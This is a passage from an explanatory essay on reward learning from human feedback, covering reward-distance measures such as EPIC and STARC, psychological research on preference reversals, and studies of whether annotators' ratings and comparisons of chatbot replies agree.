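Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn at random even if the resulting moves are physically impossible. The formula subtracts the average reward for moves out of s, adds the discounted average for moves out of s′, and subtracts a constant. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

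In the robot example, moves out of the hall have an average reward of 0.5 under the plain reward and −0.5 under the shaped one. For moves out of the kitchen, the averages are 0.5 and 3.5. Entering the kitchen therefore has a standardized value of

- plain: 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5
- shaped: −1 + 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5

The other moves work out the same way. Under both rewards, any move that ends in the kitchen gets 0.5 and any move that ends in the hall gets −0.5. The EPIC distance is 0, whereas the same formula applied to the raw numbers gives 0.79.

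The procedure preserves real differences between rewards. For single replies to one prompt, it removes only a constant and the scale. The accuracy and warmth rewards from the liver example, which were 2, 1, 3 and 1, 2, 0 for replies A, B and C, have a correlation of −1 and are as far apart as two rewards can be. EPIC can also detect differences that aren't visible in behaviour. Gleave and colleagues built two gridworld rewards for which the best route is the same on a firm floor but different on a slippery one, and the distance between them was 0.27.

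They also compared rewards learned in a simulated maze, with all the feedback generated from one true reward. The distance from the true reward was 0.04 for the reward learned from exact numerical labels and 0.07 for the one learned from comparisons. For two versions of an inverse RL method, which learns from demonstrations, it was 0.57 and 0.78. New policies trained on the first two rewards scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on the inverse RL rewards scored −27 and −31. Yet the policies that inverse RL had trained alongside its rewards scored well, at −5.4 and −5.1. The inverse RL rewards were apparently reliable along the paths those policies took but not elsewhere.

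EPIC's result depends on which moves the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, which it rewarded more than the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was almost zero when they sampled an expert's moves and 0.40 when they sampled a mixture of expert and random moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the related objection that EPIC's standardizing stage evaluates a learned reward on moves unlike any in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

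*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of successors that take the environment's real dynamics into account. One version replaces each reward with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′), where V is the total that some fixed policy would collect from a state. This removes both shaping and transfers between chance outcomes, so the two ways of assigning reward for the sticky door become identical. The method then divides each reward function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

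If the fixed policy moves the robot at random, V is 1 in both rooms under the plain reward. Under the shaped reward, V is 1 in the hall and 5 in the kitchen. Entering the kitchen gets 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the plain reward and −1 − 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 under the shaped one. The other moves match too, so the distance is again 0.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on how much someone could lose by optimizing one reward when the other was correct. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the version above had a correlation of 0.86 with that kind of loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are rougher, so their order is more informative than their size. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and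 its shaped version, though it should have been 0. They estimated 1.71 between the reward and its opposite.

### Six simulated kinds of feedback from one reward

Metz and colleagues tested how different kinds of feedback perform when they all come from the same known reward. They used ten environments: six in which a simulated body (such as a humanoid or an ant) learns to move, one robot-arm task, and three driving tasks. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between two descriptions. A description scores a cluster of similar situations and actions.

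For each environment, they collected 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from policies at various stages of training. They rated segments by dividing the range of total rewards into ten equal bands. For comparisons, they preferred the segment with the higher total reward and dropped near-ties. For corrections, they ran an expert policy from the original segment's starting state and kept its attempt only if it scored higher. They reused those expert attempts as demonstrations, pairing them with random behaviour instead of the original segments.

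The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained a new policy on each reward model, and repeated this with five datasets. No kind of feedback did best in every environment. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did better in the swimming environment. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the expert policies, while in others, including the ant environment, every kind produced policies well short of those trained on the true reward.

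In the six movement environments, most of the learned rewards correlated highly with the true one. Those learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less, which Metz and colleagues attribute to these kinds of feedback depending on the expert policy rather than directly on the reward. But correlation was a weak predictor of the trained policy's performance. The humanoid reached nearly expert performance with rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward, especially the one learned from demonstrations, while the ant did badly with rewards that correlated well.

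The humanoid result is what one would expect if some of the mismatch came from shaping or other changes that don't affect which actions are best. But Metz and colleagues used raw correlations rather than EPIC or STARC, so their results can't show how much of the mismatch was harmless. The ant might have failed because its policy led it into situations the feedback didn't cover, or because RL failed to optimize a good reward.

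They also added random noise to the feedback. In the two environments they discuss in detail, noise weakened the correlation between learned and true rewards more for ratings and comparisons than for demonstrations or descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from fitting tiny differences between similar segments.

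They also combined all six reward models into an ensemble. They put the predictions on a common scale by subtracting each model's running mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged them. A second version gave more weight to models with lower uncertainty. With the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the ensemble matched the best single kind of feedback and clearly beat the average performance of the six. With another walking body, it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse. In smaller preliminary trials with the half-cheetah, where corrections were the weakest kind of feedback, combining any two of the other kinds worked better than using either alone.

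Harmless ambiguity can't explain the failure with the walker, because a policy that is best under each of six rewards is also best under their average. Either no policy was best under all six learned rewards, or the training run failed to find one that was.

A simulation like this provides a baseline for studies of people, though it can't test whether real people have a single reward. Rewards learned from ratings and from corrections differed noticeably in how well they matched the true reward, even though both kinds of feedback came from the same values. So if the rewards learned from a real person's ratings and corrections correlate poorly, that alone is weak evidence that she values different things when she rates and when she corrects.

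## Whether people have a stable preference before they are asked

The argument for pooling different kinds of feedback assumes that a person has a stable latent reward. If that reward guides every answer, equivalent ways of asking about the same options should produce the same ranking, a property decision theorists call procedure invariance. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* compares this to weighing two objects, where a pan balance and a sliding scale both show the same one to be heavier. In this comparison, choices correspond to the pan balance and numerical judgments to the sliding scale. Since the 1960s, however, psychologists have found that a person's choices and numerical judgments often imply different preferences.

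### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs, such as these:

- Safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (worth $3.95 on average)
- Riskier bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (worth $3.94 on average)

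In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A student with stable preferences should ask more for the bet she chose in each pair.

In the second experiment, 66 students named the highest price they would pay to play each bet. In the third, 14 students played the bets for real money, and the experimenter took them through every choice and price three times before recording a final answer. The table shows how often people contradicted their own choices:

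| Experiment | Priced the riskier bet higher after choosing the safer one | Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the riskier one |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The bigger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more often people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but relative prize size was unrelated to their choices (−0.03). Their choices depended on how much they could lose on each bet, which had no comparable effect on their prices.

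In a later experiment that Slovic describes, he, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. This let them test whether reversals came from circular preferences or from prices that didn't match people's choices. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences. Most occurred because people asked too much for the riskier bet, when they would choose a smaller sum over the bet if offered both. In another experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money. This fits the idea that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as their answer.

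### Weights that depend on the question

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed a more general theory, called contingent weighting, in 1988. In one of their problems, people compared two highway safety programmes. The first saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the first. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. For example, if someone answered that the first programme would have to cost less than its actual $55 million to match the second, that suggests they preferred the second. Inferred this way, only 4% of the answers favoured the first programme.

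The theory says that the trade-off between attributes changes with the kind of response. A simple version for two qualities is

value = w · (first quality) + (1 − w) · (second quality)

where the weight w depends on the method of asking. Suppose the annotator from the liver example gives reply A a 4 for accuracy and a 1 for warmth, and gives reply B a 2 and a 4. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7, A is worth 3.1 and B is worth 2.6. If the weight falls to 0.5, A is worth 2.5 and B is worth 3. Her opinion of each quality has stayed the same, yet her preference between the replies has reversed.

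Tversky, Sattath and Slovic predicted that people would give the more important attribute more weight when choosing between options than when matching or pricing them. They suggested that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice, whereas people filling in a missing number have to work out a trade-off. The prediction doesn't settle how people weigh attributes when they give ratings. In the gambling studies, ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on probabilities, as choices did, while prices depended on payoffs. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that ratings and buying prices put gambles in different orders, but contingent weighting didn't fit the pattern they found. They proposed that people combine probabilities and payoffs by a different rule in each task.

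### One at a time or side by side

Preferences can also reverse when the form of the answer stays the same and only the number of options changes. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary or $20 for the larger one.

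Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. A quality that is hard to evaluate alone affects people's judgments more when they have something to compare it with. He tested this with 112 students who set salaries for two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the relevant language, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students rated how clearly they understood each figure on a four-point scale, averaging 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the number of programs.

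Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the resulting salaries:

| Candidate | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| More experience | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The $2,000 gap when students saw both candidates was not statistically significant by itself, and neither was the gap between the dictionaries when each student saw only one. But the change in the gap from one format to the other was highly significant in both studies.

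Hsee and colleagues also review an experiment that is closer to the difference between comparisons and ratings in AI training. Participants considered settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants compared the two, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

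For chatbots, the evaluability hypothesis predicts that side-by-side comparison will give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone. An annotator with no medical training can tell that reply B is kind but may not know that its advice is wrong. If she sees it beside reply A, the contradiction between them might make her look more closely at the facts. A doctor would probably notice the error either way, so seeing the replies together should affect her judgement less. Annotators who rate a long series of replies also remember earlier ones, so their ratings fall between separate and joint evaluation.

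### The case that people construct their preferences

Slovic uses these results to argue that people often construct a preference while they are answering. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. If people consulted a complete and stable order of preference, equivalent methods would produce the same order.
2. In experiments, the methods produce different orders, and researchers can predict the direction of the difference.
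3. The differences arise because each way of asking draws attention to different attributes and reasons.
4. No method has a special claim to reveal the true order.
5. People therefore often work out a preference on the spot instead of reading it off a "master list".

He applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. People choose among them by adjusting from a convenient number, relying on the most prominent attribute or ignoring small differences, and the question affects which strategy they use.

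The experiments support the second and third steps well, but the fifth doesn't follow from the other four. A preference might be like body temperature, which exists before anyone measures it, even if a faulty thermometer gives the wrong reading. If so, the reversals show only that at least one of the methods is biased. This may not help a developer much, because even if a true order exists, the developer still has to decide which answers to trust without knowing which method measures it correctly.

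### Noise, inexperience and easy cases

Stable preferences could look unstable if people made random errors when reporting them. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model of this kind, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If p is the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet, fitting the model to the first experiment gives p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

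The model comes closer to the first experiment's data if the prices were accurate and the choices were nearly random. But choices in the second experiment depended on how much each bet could lose, which random choices wouldn't. Students in the first experiment also described their preferences as fairly strong. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), their ratings for choices of the safer bet averaged 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when they didn't.

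One student's preference between two bets consistently reversed depending on whether he was asked to choose one or to price each. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic record that he chose the safer bet all three times. He then priced it at 400 points every time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550.

Another reply is that people need practice and a reason to take care. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the psychologists' results, at least as they applied to economics. They listed 13 possible flaws in the original work and designed experiments to address them, for instance by adding incentives and letting people say they were indifferent, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers raised the payoffs or put the money on the desk in front of participants, which reduced the reversals in at least one study but did not eliminate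 them.

Gambling experience didn't prevent preference reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* studied patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, according to Slovic, 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

Preference reversals eventually disappeared in two studies of experimental markets, by Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994. These markets combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The results fit what Plott later called the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need experience and incentives to discover them. They also fit the constructive view, because someone who loses money whenever her answers conflict has a good reason to make them agree, even if she had no preference beforehand. Annotators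 seldom work under such conditions. A developer might penalize them for disagreeing with colleagues, but that would push them to match other people's answers, not to make their own consistent.

The constructive view may also not apply to easy decisions. Slovic limits it to difficult ones, and the bets in the original experiments were hard to choose between because they had nearly equal average payoffs. An annotator who compares a correct answer with gibberish presumably doesn't need to construct a preference. But some evidence suggests that people can judge an option less favourably even when it is clearly better. Hsee (1998) found that when people judged dinnerware sets separately, they favoured a set of 24 intact pieces over one with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When they saw both sets together, they favoured the larger one. So ratings can fail to reflect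 a difference that is obvious in a direct comparison.

### Repeated ratings of chatbots

The classic experiments used gambles and consumer goods, but researchers later looked for similar problems in AI feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Some responses may be non-attitudes, which are answers people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, without holding an opinion. The concept comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions months apart.

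Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies in conversations. In PluriHarms, they rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of an annotator's score differences.

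| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Typical (median) annotator's own rate | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 |

These rates are hard to interpret. In a robustness check on PRISM with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of pairs, 54.9% of the pairs were inconsistent. In 71 of the original 136 inconsistent pairs, the two replies weren't identical, so some of the score differences may have been justified.

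The PluriHarms pairs came from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records students' grades and the other asked what personal details the school holds. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, annotators rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher in 106 responses, as the researchers expected. The 35.7% figure still includes these responses as inconsistent.

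The other three pairs of prompts are a better test, because the researchers considered the prompts in each pair equivalent apart from wording. Of 281 responses to these pairs, 70.8% differed by no more than 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Large changes in individual scores didn't always shift the average. About a quarter of annotators changed their scores by more than 30 points between the two reactor prompts, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the wording may have pushed people in one direction. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so changes like these would largely cancel out in a big sample. For two harmless questions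 about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% changed their scores that much, which supports the idea that easy cases are more stable.

The most direct evidence of unstable ratings comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four groups:

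| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A normal reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

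This breakdown doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in human feedback, because Ghafouri and colleagues included only cases in which someone scored a repeated reply inconsistently. The classification also depended on their view of the content. They treated greetings as giving people no plausible basis for a preference, so they unsurprisingly classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

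Ghafouri and colleagues returned to PluriHarms to test whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on a prompt, this time using a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much the same annotator's scores varied within random groups of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards more permissive judgments.

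That conclusion holds only if variation within a theme is a fault. Two privacy questions can differ greatly in potential harm, and an annotator who notices this will have a higher ratio than one who condemns every privacy question. Removing the high-ratio annotators could remove people who make finer distinctions, or who are just more permissive.

Ghafouri and colleagues most prominently report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted it as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to add these together. If so, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11% of prompts.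 They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

The study is good evidence that some ratings are unstable, including some from people who passed attention checks, and that wording can matter. Because both datasets contain only ratings, it can't show whether an annotator's ratings would agree with her comparisons, demonstrations or corrections. But instability in the ratings would limit how closely they could agree with anything else.

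### What "the same values" can mean

Read strictly, the claim that different kinds of feedback reflect the same values means that a person has one complete preference ranking and that every method reveals it. Preference reversals are strong evidence against this as a general rule, though it may be nearly true when one reply is better in every respect.

A weaker version is that the annotator cares about the same things however she is asked, but weighs them differently. She might always value both accuracy and warmth, while how much accuracy she would give up for warmth might depend on whether she is rating replies or comparing them. Her ratings and comparisons would then agree about many pairs of replies and conflict over those that force a trade-off. A reward model trained on both would learn a trade-off somewhere in between, which she might not endorse under either method.

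Developers could instead aim for the average of a person's answers across many contexts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But the percentage depends on which contexts the developer includes, so the developer is partly responsible for the result. Slovic and his colleagues recommended that researchers running environmental surveys accept this kind of responsibility openly and work as architects, who build a defensible statement of value with the respondent, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one that was already there.

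Or "her values" could mean the judgments she would keep after seeing that they conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for real money and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the interviewer explained how someone could exploit them. That person could sell a student the riskier bet at his own high price, let him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, buy that back at his lower price, and repeat. Two refused to change anything. The changed answers are ambiguous, since the interviewer's pressure might have created the new preferences.

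One student said he chose and priced bets by "two different models" and wouldn't change either. If an annotator likewise stands by conflicting ratings and comparisons, both can be sincere, and there may be no single order of preference for a reward model to learn.

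## Whether ratings and comparisons agree

The reversals with bets and music dictionaries don't show whether developers can safely pool annotators' ratings and comparisons of ordinary chatbot replies. That depends on how often the two conflict and how much of the conflict is random error.

### Convergent validity and reliability

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define convergent validity as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods that are as different as possible, and reliability as agreement when the methods are as similar as possible. Suppose an annotator rates two replies today and compares them next week. If she prefers the reply she rated higher, that is evidence of convergent validity, whereas repeating the comparison would test only its reliability.

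The methods therefore have to be independent, though Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Ratings and comparisons have a lot in common, since the same person reads the same text on the same sort of screen and writes nothing. If she likes long replies because they look thorough, she will probably favour them under both methods, and her ratings and comparisons will agree partly because of this shared bias.

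Random error has the opposite effect. It lowers the correlation between two methods even when they measure exactly the same thing. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of method 1 × reliability of method 2)

The correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose ratings have a reliability of 0.64, comparisons have a reliability of 0.49, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.42. The square root of 0.64 × 0.49 is 0.56, which is the highest correlation anyone could expect to see. The corrected correlation is 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.75, which suggests that the methods have much more in common than the raw figure implies.

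Some weak correlations stay weak after correcting for measurement error. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from the 1930s on schoolchildren's "school drive", measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The correlation was 0.16, and the reliabilities were 0.89 for the ratings and 0.36 for the test. Correcting for error raises the correlation only to 0.28, so the ratings and the test mostly measured different things.

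The formula assumes that errors in ratings are unrelated to errors in comparisons. That assumption fails when an annotator misreads a reply, then rates and compares it in the same sitting, because the one mistake affects both answers.

Averaging over several annotators reduces random error. If one annotator's answers have reliability r, the average of k annotators has reliability

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

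so three annotators with a reliability of 0.5 each reach 0.75 together.

Single comparisons of chatbot replies are not very reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A person's ratings are therefore unlikely to match her comparisons much more often than her comparisons match each other.

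### What the "60% disagreement" consists of

The best-known result on this question comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which collected human feedback on 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot released in early 2023. One group of 13 crowd workers rated single replies from 1 to 7, and a different group of 13 compared the pairs. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers. They then converted the ratings into choices, so a 5 and a 4 counted as a preference for the first reply, and two 5s counted as a tie.

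They report that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. The full results for people were:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: reply 1 | Comparison: reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: reply 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: reply 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons agree on 40.6% of pairs, the sum of the three diagonal cells. If they were unrelated but produced the same overall numbers of ties and wins, they would still agree on about 33% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.406 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330), or about 0.11, which is close to chance.

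Most conflicts between ratings and comparisons involve a tie. In 45.0% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. Where both produced a winner, they gave the same one 66% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

An annotator can rate two replies equally and still prefer one in a direct comparison without her values having changed. Suppose she thinks one reply deserves 5.6 and the other 6.2. On a seven-point scale she gives both a 6, but when she sees them together she picks the second. The human raters also gave a large share of replies the top score of 7, which leaves no room to rate one excellent reply above another. Finally, people comparing replies were asked to use the "equal" option sparingly, but nothing discouraged raters from giving two replies the same score.

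Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between annotators, which can serve as a benchmark here, though they don't use it this way. They checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority choice of three others, counting a match as 1 and a tie against a winner as a half, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring ratings against comparisons by the same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%, while unrelated answers would get about 56%. So ratings and comparisons disagreed about as much as different annotators' comparisons did.

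This benchmark is a little too lenient, because two labels that each combine three people's judgments should agree better than a three-person label and one person's judgment. The choice between ratings and comparisons may still have some effect, but we can't tell from the data how much, because different people did the two tasks and nobody repeated either one.

The researchers also collected both kinds of feedback on 42,000 pairs from a single model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, so differences between people play no part. Its ratings and comparisons agreed on 42.0% of pairs, compared with 38% expected by chance, and on 62% of the pairs where both produced a winner. Most of the disagreement again came from ties, partly because the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the answer changed.

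Human ratings and comparisons conflicted more often when the replies were close in quality. The ratings of the two replies differed by 1.58 points on average when both methods picked the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners. The people making comparisons also disagreed with each other more about the pairs with opposite winners. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes a similar point about AI judges, whose inconsistency and disagreement with people both depend on how close the replies are. Random error would produce this pattern. Real differences in how people weigh qualities would too, because a small change in weights can reverse only a close decision.

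### Training with one method and testing with another

Even modest differences between methods could matter if a reward model learns them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 replies, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Judges then compared the selected replies with replies from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

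When people compared the replies, Alpaca without a reward model won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the replies instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the ratings model and 4.3 points with the comparisons model.

The researchers conclude that each way of evaluating favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. When human judges compared responses, the model trained on comparisons had a clear advantage. That advantage disappeared when they gave ratings, and the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points. This lead means little, because with 553 instructions each win rate has a margin of error of around four points.

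The pattern is stronger with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. In a follow-up with a different reward model, training on ratings led by 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge rated responses, and training on comparisons led by 47.3% to 43.9% when it compared them. To check whether the different losses caused this pattern, the researchers converted the ratings into choices and trained both reward models with the same loss. Training on ratings still led by 46% to 42.0% under ratings, and training on comparisons still led by 47.3% to 45% under comparisons.

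GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training labels and the evaluation judgments, so a reward model could score well by learning GPT-3.5-Turbo's quirks in rating or comparing responses. All the models in the study are also several generations old. Even so, a developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation will count any bias the two stages share as an improvement.

### Ratings and comparisons from the same sitting

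Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference. The strength of annotators' preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two replies' helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by three or four points for 93.4% of the strongest preferences, and most often by one point for slight preferences.

Ties still caused mismatches between ratings and preferences. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, and these mismatched pairs make up about 12% of the data. In another 7.4% of the data, the ratings differed but annotators had no overall preference. The rule that gave the 60% figure would therefore count roughly 20% of the pairs in this data as conflicts because of ties, compared with 45% in the earlier study.

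Part of the improvement probably comes from the procedure. Annotators rated and compared replies in the same task, so someone who had just given reply A a 4 and reply B a 2 could see that preferring B would look inconsistent. Her preference may have repeated her ratings, and any mistake she made in reading the replies would have affected both. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two methods are not very independent, so the correlation lies between reliability and convergent validity.

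The researchers also kept only the three most similar answers for each pair of replies. Annotators answered on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If five annotators answer −2, 1, 2, 2 and 2, only the three 2s remain. The discarded −2 may have been a careless click, or its annotator may have cared more about a quality that the first reply had. The researchers then dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining answers were more than two steps apart. Together, the two filters raised agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.489 to 0.843.

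By a rough calculation, filtering alone could raise a correlation of 0.80 to 0.90. If kappa approximates the reliability of one annotator, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.74 before filtering and 0.94 after it, which gives that increase under the attenuation formula. The true effect may be smaller, because keeping the most similar answers makes annotators look more alike than they are. Filtering probably doesn't explain most of the 0.90, but the influence of one answer on the next might.

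Because the ratings and comparisons covered the same replies, Wang and colleagues could also compare reward models trained on each. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two replies higher:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
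| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The differences are small, and combining the methods helped slightly. But two reward models can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Many RewardBench tasks have a clear answer, such as correct code against incorrect code, so they are of little use for measuring how each reward model weighs warmth against accuracy in a response. In early experiments, the team also tried converting ratings into comparisons by subtracting one score from the other, but training a Bradley-Terry model on them gave lacklustre results. If ratings contained all the information in comparisons, this conversion should have worked better.

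### The same experts, two days apart

A better test would use the same people but separate the tasks, and one study comes close. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, each expert compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same five criteria.

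Experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. On a scale where 1 means all five experts produced the same ranking, agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The difference was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, which are the hardest to define. Comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, while ratings took 7, because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons for every rating it received. The researchers report that comparisons still produced more agreement when both methods used the same number of judgments.

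Higher agreement among experts makes comparisons more reliable, but it doesn't show that ratings and comparisons measure the same thing. Zhao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between two formulas for combining the ratings and comparisons. Both formulas used the same comparisons and the same reference scores, so the correlation doesn't show whether the experts' ratings matched their comparisons.

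Their data could be used to test whether ratings and comparisons agree. Two experts' rankings correlated at 0.739 on average when both compared paintings and at 0.621 when both rated them. If the two methods order paintings by the same underlying quality, one expert's comparisons should correlate with another expert's ratings at about √(0.739 × 0.621), or 0.68. A much lower figure would be evidence that experts judge paintings differently when they compare them than when they rate them. The published analysis measures agreement within each method but not between the two.

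### Why scores and choices differ

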